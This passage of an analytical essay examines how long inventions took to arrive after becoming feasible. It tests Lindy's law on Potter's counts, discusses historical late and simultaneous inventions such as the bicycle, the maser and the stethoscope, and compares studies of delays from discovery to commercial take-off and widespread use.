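Potter's counts also allow a rough test of Lindy's law, although the calculation here isn't his. Fifty years after their earliest plausible dates, 59 of the 166 inventions had not yet appeared, and after 100 years, 30 still had not. So 51 per cent of the inventions that had already waited 50 years waited at least 50 more. The strict law with α = 1 predicts 50 per cent.

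The table compares the counts with those predicted by the strict law, starting from the 59 inventions still missing after 50 years, and by a constant hazard rate that would also leave 59 missing at that point.

| Years since the plausible date | Still missing | Strict Lindy's law | Constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 100 | 30 | 29.5 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 3 | practically 0 |

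If the hazard rate were constant, the chance of 30 or more inventions still being missing after a century would be only about 1 per cent, and the eight gaps of over 1,000 years would be virtually impossible. Between 100 and 1,000 years, the gaps are even longer than the strict law predicts, with an α of about 0.6.

Measuring from the straightforward date gives a similar answer over a shorter span. Fewer than 83 inventions took more than ten years from that date. The strict law predicts that a fifth of them, at most 16, would take more than fifty years, and 16 actually did.

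Inventions after 1900 fit less well. Fifteen of the 60 took more than ten years, so the strict law predicts that about three of those would take more than fifty years. None did, which would have about a 3.5 per cent chance of happening if the law held.

These counts are small. If each of the 59 inventions had an even chance of waiting another 50 years, the number that did could easily fall anywhere between about 22 and 37. Potter also describes the gaps of over 100 years as averages, which suggests that Claude gave more than one figure for some inventions. The 30 and the 59 may therefore not come from exactly the same set of dates.

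The match with α = 1 is still striking, but a mixed population could produce it, as with the warehouse lamps. The list includes some inventions that had eager customers and well-funded laboratories, and others that almost nobody was looking for. The first group arrived quickly, so most of the inventions that still hadn't arrived a century after becoming possible belonged to the second.

Crawford expects longer gaps when less effort went into invention because populations were smaller, fewer people had an education and there was less money for experiments. Measured in hours of skilled work, a gap from the year 500 to 1850 might be only a few times as long as a gap of forty years in the twentieth century.

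### Counting only the inventions that arrived

Like other records of past inventions, Potter's list leaves out inventions that nobody has made yet. His figure of 64 per cent is the share of successful inventions that arrived within 50 years of the plausible date. The share of all feasible inventions would be lower, but nobody knows by how much.

The list also includes only inventions that arrived between 1800 and 1970. Suppose that 100 devices became buildable in the year 500, and that people made 90 of them before 1800, eight between 1800 and 1970, and the other two not at all so far. Only the eight would be on the list, all with gaps of at least 1,300 years. A reader might conclude that everything buildable in 500 took that long to arrive, when 90 of the 100 devices took less time, perhaps much less.

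This distorts the overall mix of short and long gaps because science and manufacturing made far more inventions possible in the nineteenth century than in the ninth. Inventions that became possible recently can have had only short gaps, and they make up a disproportionate share of the list, as recent conjectures did in Hisano and Sornette's. The mix would not be distorted if inventions had become buildable at a steady rate and the typical wait had never changed.

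The eight longest gaps show how much depends on the inventions that had still not arrived by 1970. An invention that arrived by 1970 after a gap of more than 1,000 years must have been buildable before 970, so in 1800 it had been missing for at least 830 years. Under the strict law, its chance of arriving in the next 170 years was at most 170/1,000, or 17 per cent. For eight such inventions to arrive, we would expect at least 47 to have been buildable but missing in 1800, and about 39 of them should still have been missing in 1970.

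Nobody has a list of 39 world-changing devices that craftsmen could have made before 970 and that were still missing a thousand years later. There may have been that many, since an invention nobody has thought of is hard to notice. Or there may never have been so many, and the chance of arrival may have risen sharply after 1800 as engineers, workshops and customers multiplied. In that case, Lindy's law would have been badly wrong in 1800 about the eight inventions that make up the long tail in Potter's results. It would have predicted at least another 830 years for each, but they all arrived within 170.

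The study gives forecasters some reason to expect a fairly short wait once the last obstacle to a pending technology is gone. But they can't use it to predict when that obstacle will go, and for the aeroplane, by far the longer part of the wait came before 1888.

### Why the gaps get shorter

Potter's graphs show the average and median gaps falling between 1800 and 1970. Of the 106 inventions that arrived before 1900, 29 (27 per cent) had gaps of over 100 years, compared with one of the 60 that arrived after it. Potter infers that inventing has become more efficient, with people noticing and using opportunities sooner.

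Inventors may have become quicker, and there are good reasons to expect this, such as larger research budgets and faster communication. But the gaps would have shrunk to some extent anyway, because twentieth-century inventions depend on recent components, which limits how long their gaps can be. The transistor dates from 1947 and depended on a theory that physicists worked out around 1930, so its gap could not have been much more than 17 years. A simple medical instrument made of wood could have a gap of 2,000 years.

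Potter's list ends at 1970, which has a similar effect. The list leaves out an invention that became feasible in 1940 and arrived in 1985, a gap of 45 years. Any invention on the list that became feasible in 1940 has a gap of at most 30 years.

A fairer test would compare hazard rates: of the inventions that were feasible but not yet made at the start of each decade, the share that arrived in the next ten years. Suppose 40 were outstanding in 1850, many of them feasible since antiquity, and ten arrived by 1860. Suppose 12 were outstanding in 1950, nearly all of them only recently feasible, and three arrived by 1960. The rate is 25 per cent in both decades, so inventors were no quicker to take up an opportunity in the 1950s, even though the average gap between feasibility and arrival would be much shorter. The real counts would also have to include feasible inventions that nobody ever made,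 which are missing from the record.

A longer list would at least reduce the problem at the end of Potter's list. *Three Centuries of Technological Innovation* (Okie, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compiles more than 400 major inventions from 1690 to 1990, so using it would add inventions that became feasible before 1970 but arrived between 1970 and 1990. Asking several models Potter's question about each invention, and asking historians to date a sample without seeing the models' answers, would show how much the dates depend on who supplies them.

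## Late inventions and simultaneous inventions in the historical record

The longest waits in Potter's results fit what the economist Alex Tabarrok, writing on the blog Marginal Revolution in 2010, called "ideas behind their time", which people could have had much earlier but didn't. He contrasted them with the more familiar ideas ahead of their time, such as Leonardo's helicopter, and ideas so ripe that several people have them at once, such as the telephone. His examples of ideas behind their time were experimental economics, randomised clinical trials and the film effect called bullet time. In 2026, after reading Potter's study, he singled out the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete.

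Sociologists have collected cases of simultaneous invention, which seem to show that technologies arrive soon after they become possible. If three people independently build the same device within a few years, its chance of arriving in any one year was probably high, so the first one probably didn't take long. But if a device could have been built for a thousand years before anyone made it, that chance must have been tiny. There are many known examples of both.

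### The bicycle

Crawford (2019) traced the bicycle back to the early 1400s, when the Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described a four-wheeled carriage that its driver would move by pulling on a loop of rope. The French mathematician Jacques Ozanam discussed the problem of building a human-powered carriage in 1696. Several inventors built such carriages. One reached six miles an hour in 1774, and Jean-Pierre Blanchard got another the dozen miles from Paris to Versailles. None caught on, presumably because they were too big and heavy.

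Karl von Drais, a forest official in Baden, also began with four wheels, in 1813, and tried two in 1817. The rider sat astride a wooden frame and pushed off the ground with his feet, reaching up to 12 miles an hour. The machine was a fad in 1818 and 1819. Pedals were in use in France by the 1860s, and the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, appeared around 1870. John Starley brought out the first commercially successful chain-driven bicycle in 1885, and John Dunlop introduced the inflatable tyre in 1888.

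Bad roads are a popular explanation for the delay, and IEEE Spectrum's *It Took the Bicycle 200 Years to Find Its Way* gives them part of the blame, along with the weight of Drais's machine. But roads mostly improved after bicycles became common, partly because cyclists campaigned for it. Competition from horses doesn't explain much either, since a bicycle cost less to buy and ate nothing. (A food crisis in 1816 made horses scarce and may have spurred Drais on, but he had been working on the problem since 1813.)

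Materials are a better explanation for the delay. Making light chains and gears of even quality probably required the metalworking of the later nineteenth century. Crawford also thinks inflatable tyres were crucial, because without them riders had put up with the penny-farthing, which absorbed the bumps but could throw them over the front wheel. Yet a wooden frame and iron-rimmed wheels were enough for an experiment, so materials can't easily explain why there is no record of anyone trying two wheels before 1817. If Drais's machine did depend on brass bearings, as Crawford later heard, they would account for part of that delay. The rest seems to be because nobody had thought of the design, as inventors had spent four hundred years trying to copy the horse-drawn carriage instead of the horse.

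In 2019, Crawford concluded that the deepest causes were economic and cultural. A society needs enough surplus for customers to buy novelties and for people to tinker, as Drais could because his post left him plenty of free time. *Inventing the Bicycle*, a post on a patent blog, connects this with Taleb's observation that a remarkable number of English country clergymen were inventors or naturalists. But a lack of surplus should delay all inventions about equally, and Europeans were already making watches in the 1500s. By 2022, in Roots of Progress, Crawford no longer found the bicycle's late arrival surprising. He thought materials, manufacturing and market size explained it fairly well.

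A forecaster in 1817 who counted from Fontana would have found that a useful human-powered vehicle had been missing for about 400 years. Under Lindy's law, it would have had a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 1885.

### The maser

Townes and his students at Columbia University had a maser working in 1954, but no missing part obviously explains why one wasn't built earlier. A maser amplifies microwaves using an effect Einstein described in 1917, in which a passing wave can make an excited molecule release its energy as more of the same wave. It also needs a supply of excited molecules and a metal cavity that keeps the waves passing through them.

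A plausible reason for the decades of delay that (Roughly) Daily describes is that physicists and engineers didn't know each other's fields. Physicists knew about Einstein's effect but had little reason to build oscillators. Radio engineers built oscillators every day, by feeding an amplifier's output back into its input, but few had studied quantum theory.

The Second World War changed this by putting many physicists, including Townes, to work on radar. Others soon had the same idea. Joseph Weber described a related amplifier in 1952, and Nikolai Basov and Aleksandr Prokhorov developed the maser independently in Moscow. The maser is therefore both a late invention and a multiple invention. It arrived 37 years after Einstein's paper, but only about nine years after the end of the war, when people with both kinds of training became common.

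Potter's method can't use the later date because his imaginary team already knows what it is trying to build. The later date is more useful to a forecaster than the earlier one, since an observer in 1945 could have counted the people trained in both fields.

### Anaesthetics and the stethoscope

The Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishū operated under general anaesthesia in 1804, using a drug made from poisonous plants. Potter illustrates the danger of medical trial and error with Hanaoka, who "crippled his mother and blinded his wife" while working out the dose. This is good evidence that Hanaoka's mixture was dangerous.

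A lack of demand explains much less about ether, which chemists had known how to make since the sixteenth century. By the early nineteenth century people were inhaling ether and nitrous oxide for fun, and Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery. Little came of his suggestion for four decades. Then three Americans acted within five years: Crawford Long operated with ether in 1842, Horace Wells tried nitrous oxide on dental patients in 1844, and William Morton gave a public demonstration of ether in Boston in October 1846. A London surgeon was using ether by December. Surgeons took it up so quickly that a lack of demand had evidently not been holding them back, at least by the 1840s. They may not have believed that painless surgery was possible until they saw it.

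The danger of experimenting explains even less about the delay of the stethoscope, because a wooden tube is harmless. René Laennec made the first stethoscope in 1816 from a rolled-up sheaf of paper. A craftsman in ancient Rome could have made one too, but a Roman doctor would not have known what the sounds meant. Laennec worked that out by listening to patients and later examining the bodies of those who died, which the Paris hospitals of his time made possible on a large scale. If doctors needed that knowledge before the tube was useful, the stethoscope was late by decades at most, and it is counted among the longest waits only because the wait is measured from when the tube could first have been made.

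### Cotton gins, shuttles and suitcases

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which separates cotton fibre from the seeds, consisted of a wooden box, a wire mesh and a drum with wire teeth. No lack of materials or techniques had delayed its invention. Crawford notes that the gin was so simple that plantation owners made their own copies by hand, which cost Whitney most of his royalties.

The market for cotton had probably changed by the time Whitney invented his gin. Indian workers had long used a roller gin, which suited long-fibred cotton. Whitney's machine was for the short-fibred cotton that grew well in the inland American South. Demand for that cotton grew rapidly only after English inventors mechanised spinning in the 1760s and 1770s, so the wait for his gin was more like a few decades than a few thousand years.

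The late arrival of the flying shuttle is harder to explain. John Kay devised it in 1733, letting a weaver throw the shuttle across the loom by pulling a cord. The economic historian Anton Howes, whom Crawford quotes, points out that Kay added only some wood and string, and that wool had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages, so the materials and the market had existed for centuries. Weavers later drove Kay out of the country, and fear of that reaction may have deterred others, but Howes thinks that when people don't innovate, it is often because the idea never occurs to them.

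Taleb's favourite example of a late invention is the wheeled suitcase. In a passage from *Antifragile* that *Inventing the Bicycle* quotes, he says it arrived nearly six thousand years after the wheel and about three decades after the first moon landing. The second figure is wrong. Bernard Sadow applied for his American patent on rolling luggage in 1970, the year after the landing, and the airline pilot Robert Plath devised the upright version with a long handle in 1987.

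The first figure is correct but not very informative, because a wheeled suitcase needed more than the wheel. Small wheels are no use on cobbles or mud. A wheeled suitcase is worth buying if travellers carry their own bags for long distances over smooth floors, as they do in a large airport. The wait was a decade or two if we count from the spread of such airports in the 1950s and 1960s. Roots of Progress treats wheeled luggage as a niche product whose timing needs no special explanation.

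### Delays that shrink on inspection

Tabarrok accepts that closer study often turns up a missing precursor, such as the telescopes that sailors needed to read flags. Potter suggests similar explanations for several other late inventions on his list. Elisha Otis's safety brake for lifts had little use until steam engines made lifts more common, and barbed wire had little use until ranchers wanted to enclose very large areas.

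These explanations leave a few inventions that Potter thinks would have been useful earlier, though he allows that there may have been good reasons for the delay. They include Thomas Blanchard's lathe for copying irregular shapes, James Neilson's method of blowing hot air into iron furnaces, and the safety pin. The safety pin is a doubtful example because the Romans fastened their cloaks with brooches that had a spring and a catch. If those count as safety pins, the invention came very early.

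People usually look for a missing prerequisite when an invention seems late, but rarely check inventions that seem to have arrived on time. The search can therefore only lower the estimated average delay. Studying the seemingly punctual inventions as carefully might show that some did not need their supposed last prerequisite and were therefore late.

### From Ogburn and Thomas to Merton

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of independent discoveries and inventions in 1922. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the list had 148 entries, and Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. Kelly (2010) reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton later reanalysed the list and found the inventors more or less interchangeable.

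Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which implies that discoveries with only one discoverer are the ones that need explaining. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarises the explanation: a discovery with one author would have been a multiple if somebody had not forestalled the others. Merton argued partly from the case of Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other scientists later made again, and partly from how much scientists worry about priority.

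Merton's claim is hard to test. Once a discovery is public, others stop looking for it, so we can't observe whether a second person would have succeeded. Merton could count every multiple discovery as evidence for his claim, and treat every discovery made by only one person as one that others would have made if they had kept looking.

Merton was more careful in a later paper, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He says discoveries are inevitable only under "still poorly identified" conditions, because historians usually know who succeeded but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed.

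Suppose ten teams work independently on a problem, and each has a 20 per cent chance of solving it within a decade. At least one will succeed 89 per cent of the time, and two or more will succeed 62 per cent of the time. A historian who saw two successes might call the discovery inevitable. But if a research council had funded only one team to avoid duplication, the chance of success would have been 20 per cent. Merton warned that avoiding duplication in this way could prevent discoveries altogether.

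Deciding whether two inventions are the same also takes judgement. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines the phenomenon as two or more people independently producing a "similar" theory, form, model or invention. Gustaf de Laval invented a steam turbine in 1882, and Charles Parsons invented a different type in 1884. They count as a pair if the invention is defined broadly as the steam turbine, but not if it is defined as Parsons's design.

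### Potter's 38 per cent and Clancy's 8 per cent

Ogburn, Thomas and Merton listed only discoveries that more than one person made independently, so their lists can't show how common such discoveries are. Potter's 2025 essay, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, at least starts from a fixed list of 190 famous inventions. Of these, 105 (55 per cent) had some parallel effort, and in 72 (38 per cent of the list) more than one party succeeded or came close.

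The other 33 include descriptions of mechanisms that could plausibly have worked and serious attempts that failed. Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for something like a transistor counts as a description, although he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one. Wilhelm Ostwald's unsuccessful work on making ammonia counts as a serious attempt because he used high pressure and metal catalysts, the approach that worked for Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch.

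Potter tried to leave out copies. Thomas Hancock, for example, developed a process for vulcanising rubber, but apparently only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Other cases are unclear. Werner von Siemens had access to a publication about Fyodor Pirotsky's electric tram, but nobody seems to know whether he used it. Potter generally accepted historians' judgment when they described two efforts as independent.

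The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gives much lower figures, because the studies he uses include the thousands of minor results nobody writes histories about. In 1966 Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, this would happen to about 2.5 per cent of projects. Hill and Stein studied research on the shapes of proteins, where teams register their results before publication, and found independent discovery for 2.9 per cent of proteins.

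Clancy estimates that at most about 8 per cent of patents are reinvented in a later decade. He starts with 1.4 million American patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners cited about 14 per cent of them as grounds for rejecting an application filed between 2008 and 2017 as not new. Many applicants can overcome such a rejection by narrowing their claims, so he uses another sample to estimate how often the application fails. In that sample, 56 per cent of applications received a rejection of this kind and 32 per cent never became patents. If lack of novelty caused all of those failures, 57 per cent of the rejected applications failed (32 divided by 56), so the true share is at most that. Multiplying 14 per cent by 57 per cent gives 8 per cent.

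Clancy hesitates to put much weight on the result. Some of the rejected applicants were probably adapting a patent they had read, which would make 8 per cent too high. Other people found the earlier patent in a search and dropped their project, which would make it too low. His second patent figure is lower still. Between 1998 and 2014 the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equivalent to about 0.02 per cent of successful applications. (Potter quotes this as 0.02 per cent a year, but it is a share of applications.)

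Much of the difference between 38 and 8 per cent probably comes from the choice of inventions, because important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's main data, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Potter also counts near-successes, which would rarely lead to a rejected patent application, and work that people did before the invention existed. The 8 per cent covers only later applications, from people who could have looked the invention up.

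### What a second inventor implies about the wait for the first

If independent inventors arrive at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that a second one arrives within w years of the first is 1 − e^(−rw), and the mean wait for each new arrival is 1/r. If 8 per cent of inventions get a second inventor within ten years, r is −ln(0.92)/10, or about 0.0083 a year, and the mean wait is 120 years. If the rate was the same before the first success, this is also the mean wait between an invention becoming feasible and someone first inventing it.

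Potter gives no window within which a second effort must fall, so using his figures means assuming one.

| Share with a second inventor | Assumed window | Implied mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Clancy, patents) | 10 years | 120 years |
| 38% (Potter, success or near-success) | 5 years | 10 years |
| 38% | 10 years | 21 years |
| 38% | 30 years | 63 years |
| 55% (Potter, any parallel effort) | 10 years | 12 years |

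With a ten-year window, Potter's 38 per cent implies that 91 per cent of inventions should arrive within 50 years of becoming feasible, close to the 90 per cent he found in 2026 when counting from the straightforward date. With a 30-year window, the prediction drops to 55 per cent. There is no strong reason to prefer ten years, because attempts at the same invention can be decades apart: Lilienfeld was 22 years ahead of the transistor patent, and British inventors made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper over 45 years.

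The rate also differs between inventions, which raises the mean wait more than the median. Suppose half of all inventions have a 70 per cent chance of a second inventor within ten years and the other half have a 6 per cent chance. The average chance is still 38 per cent, but the mean wait is about 8 years for the first half and 162 for the second. The overall mean is 85 years, four times the figure in the table, while the median rises only from 15 years to about 18.

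The implied wait is too short when inventors' efforts aren't fully independent. If Siemens did get the idea for his tram from Pirotsky, his tram shows only that the idea spread. The implied wait is too long when a first success makes rivals give up, because the record then omits inventors who would have succeeded soon afterwards.

Clancy discusses two periods when scientific news could not travel freely. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that citations of the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent and that the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike each year. If existing knowledge had put most results within reach of any capable researcher, the two groups should have kept finding the same things. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on the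 kind of problem that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively.

These cases support a low yearly rate of discovery for ordinary results. Clancy calculates that if a missed idea has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of being found each year, it has a 54 to 67 per cent chance of still being missing after twenty years. He suggests that the yearly rate might be 10 per cent for an important idea, which would reduce the chance of its still being missing to 12 per cent. He expects ideas to be most at risk of a long wait when their importance becomes clear only afterwards.

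Potter's count is also evidence on whether inventors became quicker between 1800 and 1970. If they did, more inventions should have had a second inventor within any given number of years. He found no clear change in the share of inventions with parallel efforts, and the share with several near-successes may even have fallen in the twentieth century. This gives some support to the suspicion that the gaps in his later study shrink partly because of how the list was made. The evidence is far from conclusive, because faster communication would also have led more rivals to give up early.

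### Two lists from one population

Tabarrok's examples and Ogburn and Thomas's list could both come from inventions that all had the same chance of arriving each year. If 10,000 inventions each had a constant hazard rate of 5 per cent a year from the day they became feasible, and inventors kept arriving at that rate after the first success, the mean wait would be 20 years. About 67 of the inventions would still take more than a century, and about 3,900 would have a second inventor within ten years of the first.

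A writer interested in missed opportunities could write a book about the 67 late inventions, and a sociologist could write about the 3,900. Neither could calculate the 5 per cent from their own list, because they would also need to know the total number of inventions. People would also be tempted to explain each of the 67 delays separately, although in this example they are all due to chance.

Potter's count of 190 inventions excludes any that nobody made. Suppose successful inventors come across ideas at random, with an average of 0.89 inventors per idea over some period. Out of 100 ideas, about 41 would then have no inventor, 37 would have one and 22 would have two or more. Those 22 multiples make up about 38 per cent of the 59 ideas that become inventions, the same share as in Potter's count. A historian would have no record of the other 41. Their number depends heavily on the assumption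 of randomness, and a different account of how inventors choose problems could produce the same 38 per cent with far more missed ideas, or hardly any.

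## Measured delays from discovery to product to widespread use

Delays after the first working model are better documented than the feasibility dates that Potter had to estimate. Patents, company histories and sales figures show roughly when someone had a prototype, when customers could first buy the product and when large numbers of people owned one. The measured delay can still vary by decades depending on which events mark its start and end, as with the ballpoint pen.

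### From discovery to prototype

In the late 1870s, experiments with selenium showed that light can produce an electric current, but Bell Laboratories didn't make its silicon solar cell until 1954. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) says that for many technologies the basic science came several decades before the first laboratory version. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks gives the example of neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. The first mathematical models of neurons appeared in 1943 and a standard version in 1960, but neural networks didn't overtake other methods of labelling images until 2012. He thinks a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.

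Two economists tried to measure the typical delay and got very different answers. James Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, compared the growth of academic research with productivity in American manufacturing and found a lag of roughly 20 years. Edwin Mansfield (1991), in *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, asked 76 large American firms about products and processes that, without recent academic research, they would have developed much later or not at all. On average, these reached the market about 7 years after the research.

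Adams's lag should be longer than Mansfield's, because an industry becomes more productive only some time after the first sale. But Mansfield also counted research as recent only if it was at most 15 years old when the product came out, so a product based on 40-year-old physics couldn't add a 40-year delay to his average.

Many patents cite scientific papers, so the time between a paper's date and the patent's offers another measure of the delay. But these citations mainly establish what the patent legally covers, so they may include papers the inventor never used and omit some that the inventor did use.

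### From patent to take-off

*Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) covers 32 household products that succeeded in the United States. The median time from the last patent before launch to the first year of noticeable sales was 7 years. The electric carving knife took less than a year, and the dishwasher took 23 years.

These delays are measured from the last patent, which makes them shorter than if they were measured from the first. The zip was first patented in 1893, the modern version was patented in 1913, and sales began to take off only in the 1930s. Counting from the first patent would add 20 years to the zip's delay.

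A new product may sell slowly for years before demand jumps. Personal computers were on the market in 1974 but didn't take off until 1982, when sales almost quadrupled to more than 3 million. *Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997) dates a take-off to the first year in which sales growth passes a threshold that depends on how large sales already are.

Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, give dates for the early period of slow sales for 30 products sold in the United States, from the sewing machine to the optical disc drive. The median time from first sale to take-off was 10 years by their dates. The compact disc player took 2 years and the electric blanket took 37. About half of the products took between 6 and 22 years.

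Golder and Tellis attribute take-offs to falling prices, but Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus (2002) disagree. In *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, they argue that the first versions of a product are primitive and sell badly, and that sales take off after new firms enter the market and improve the product. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, Agarwal says that price by itself is unimportant. Bayus and colleagues later found that rapid price cuts may delay a take-off by discouraging new firms from entering. If they are right, counting the firms entering a market would help a forecaster more than counting the years since the first sale.

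The 30 waits also allow a rough test of Lindy's law. The strict law, with α = 1, predicts that half of the products still waiting to take off will remain each time the age doubles. Five years after first sale, 25 products had not taken off; 14 still hadn't after ten years, and 8 after twenty. These counts fit the prediction well, but the law also predicts that four of the last eight would take more than forty years, and none did.

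The missing long waits are weak evidence against the law, however, because the sample contains only markets that eventually took off.

### From prototype to wide use

Gross and colleagues measured how long 13 technologies took to get from the first laboratory prototype to widespread commercialisation. They define this as the point when the number in use reaches 20 per cent of its peak, or of the latest figure if the number is still growing. For power generation they used installed capacity instead. The median time was 32 years, ranging from 20 years for the LCD television to 69 for the car.

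Methods of generating electricity took a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the other products. One likely reason is that a power station lasts for decades, so its owner rarely needs a new one. Products that replaced something similar tended to spread faster (a median of 27 years) than those that created a new market (35.5 years). LCD televisions, for example, could use existing broadcasts. But there are only four or five products in each of these groups, and two of the four new-market products, the video recorder and the cash card, took under 30 years.

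Other studies of energy report much faster and much slower changes, mostly because they measure something else. The ten cases in Elektor's *How Long Will It Take?* took between 1 and 16 years, and one of them, French nuclear power, took about a decade. Gross and colleagues give 39 years for French nuclear power because they count from the reactor research of 1941, whereas the shorter figure covers only the period when France was switching to it. In *Historical energy transitions*, the fastest change of energy source within a single sector took 30 years, and changes across a whole economy took much longer.

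A technology can also be common in one country long before it reaches another. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption dates for 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

| From | To | Study and sample | Typical delay | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic research | Higher productivity | Adams, American manufacturing | about 20 years | – |
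| Academic research | First sale | Mansfield, 76 American firms | about 7 years (mean) | research at most 15 years old |
| Last patent before launch | Noticeable sales | Kohli and colleagues, 32 household products | 7 years (median) | 0–23 |
| First sale | Take-off | Bayus and colleagues, 30 products | 10 years (median) | 2–37 |
| Noticeable sales | Peak sales | Kohli and colleagues, 28 of the 32 products | 19.6 years (mean) | 2–49 |
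| Laboratory prototype | First sale | Gross and colleagues, 13 technologies | 18 years (median) | 5–37 |
| First sale | 20 per cent of peak use | Gross and colleagues, same 13 | 18 years (median) | 8–46 |
| Laboratory prototype | 20 per cent of peak use | Gross and colleagues, same 13 | 32 years (median) | 20–69 |
| Invention | Adoption in a given country | Comin and Hobijn, 15 technologies | 45 years (mean) | – |

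The rows don't form a continuous timeline, because the studies use different products and different dates. For example, Gross and colleagues date the car's arrival on the market to the Ford Model T in 1908. Bayus and colleagues date it to 1890 and put the end of the slow early period before takeoff in 1908. Kohli and colleagues date the microwave oven's arrival on the market to 1955, while Bayus and colleagues date the home microwave's to 1970.

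Medians from successive stages also can't be added, even when they come from the same study. In Gross and colleagues' work, each of the two stages has a median of 18 years, but the median for the two combined is 32 years, not 36.

### The mobile phone from start to finish

The mobile phone appears in all three of the product studies, and their dates for it agree unusually well.

| Event | Year | Years since the previous event |
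|---|---|---|
| Hertz demonstrates radio waves | about 1888 | – |
| Invention | 1970 | about 82 |
| First sale in the United States | 1983 | 13 |
| Take-off | 1986 | 3 |
| 20 per cent of peak use | 1999 | 13 |

The mobile phone took 29 years to go from invention to wide use. Only three of those were the slow period between the first sale and take-off, which makes it one of the fastest products on record by that measure, but it took more than a century counting from the discovery of the underlying physics.

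The mobile phone needed more than one advance in the 82 years before 1970. Engineers used radio for telegraphy, broadcasting and police cars long before they had a practical way to give thousands of callers in one city their own channels. The science stage is therefore the hardest to use in a forecast. In 1900 nobody knew that Hertz's waves would lead to a mobile phone, so nobody could have started counting the years until it arrived.

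A slow start might mean that the later stages will be slow too. Kohli and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between the time from patent to noticeable sales and the time from there to peak sales. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.) The dishwasher had the longest delay in both stages, at 23 years and then 49. This resembles the broad form of Lindy's law, applied from one stage to the next, and they found that knowing the first delay improved early sales forecasts.

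The pattern may not hold generally. In the dates that Gross and colleagues give for their 13 technologies, the time from prototype to first sale has almost no correlation with the time from first sale to wide use. Compact fluorescent bulbs went on sale within five years of their invention but took another 27 to become common in Britain. Efficient combined-cycle gas power stations were slow to reach the British market but then spread quickly. The design dated from 1949, but regulations restricted the use of gas for electricity from 1975 to 1990. The stations reached wide use five years after the restrictions ended.

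### Whether the delays have shortened

Seven of Gross and colleagues' 13 technologies were invented before 1960, and these took a median of 44 years to reach wide use. None of the six later ones is listed as taking more than 33 years. This doesn't show that technologies now spread faster because, as with the 1970 cut-off on Potter's list, the delays would seem to shrink even if nothing had changed.

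Suppose half of all technologies take 20 years to spread and the other half take 60, whenever they are invented. A researcher in 2016 who looks at inventions from 1940 will find that all of them have finished spreading, in an average of 40 years. Among inventions from 1980, only the fast half will have finished, so the measured average will be 20 years. The delay seems to have halved because the slow inventions from 1980 aren't in the data yet.

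Gross and colleagues chose technologies that were already successful, and their data ran up to 2016. The LCD television's prototype dates from 1988, so the longest delay they could have recorded for it was 28 years. Their older group also includes all four methods of generating electricity, which are slow for other reasons.

The study made one exception to its rule about success by listing LED lights as taking 24 years, although by 2016 they made up only 0.6 per cent of the bulbs in British homes and hadn't reached wide use by the study's definition. The 24 years is therefore a minimum, like the ages of the open conjectures in Bergal's study. If LEDs take 39 years or more, the median for the 13 technologies would rise from 32 to 39 years.

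A technology that is still growing can also seem to have reached widespread use too early. The United States had 258 million household vehicles in 2014 and passed a fifth of that number in 1954, which gives the car a delay of 69 years. The same study done in 1954, when there were 53 million vehicles, would have used a threshold of about 10.6 million. Americans already owned that many in the early 1920s, so the car's delay would have been less than 40 years.

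The error is much smaller for a technology that grows quickly. Gross and colleagues give grid-connected solar power in Germany 55 years, from 1954 to 2009. Germany has since more than doubled its solar capacity, to over 100 gigawatts. Capacity passed a fifth of that new total in about 2011, so using the updated figures lengthens the delay by only about two years.

Kohli and colleagues' sample has the same problem in its measure of the time from launch to peak sales. Newer products peaked sooner, with a correlation of −0.61 between launch year and time to peak. But the correlation excludes the video recorder, the compact disc player, the personal computer and the mobile phone, because their sales were still rising. Personal computer sales kept growing into the 2000s, so their time to peak was at least 25 years, well above the average of 19.6.

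The 30 waits for take-off are better evidence of a real change. Products that went on sale before 1940 took a median of 17 years to take off, and later ones took 8. Even the newest products had been on sale for more than 15 years when the 2007 study appeared, so it is fairer to compare only those that took off within 15 years. The medians are then 10 years for the older products and 6 for the newer ones. Part of this gap may reflect a shift towards electronics, and the groups of 7 and 12 products are small.

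Comin and Hobijn likewise found that countries adopted newer technologies sooner. But Kohli and colleagues found no trend in the time from the last patent to noticeable sales (the correlation with launch year was 0.02). The evidence for faster progress is therefore mainly that buyers take up products faster once they are on sale. There is little sign that firms now turn finished inventions into products faster.

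### Brooks's rule

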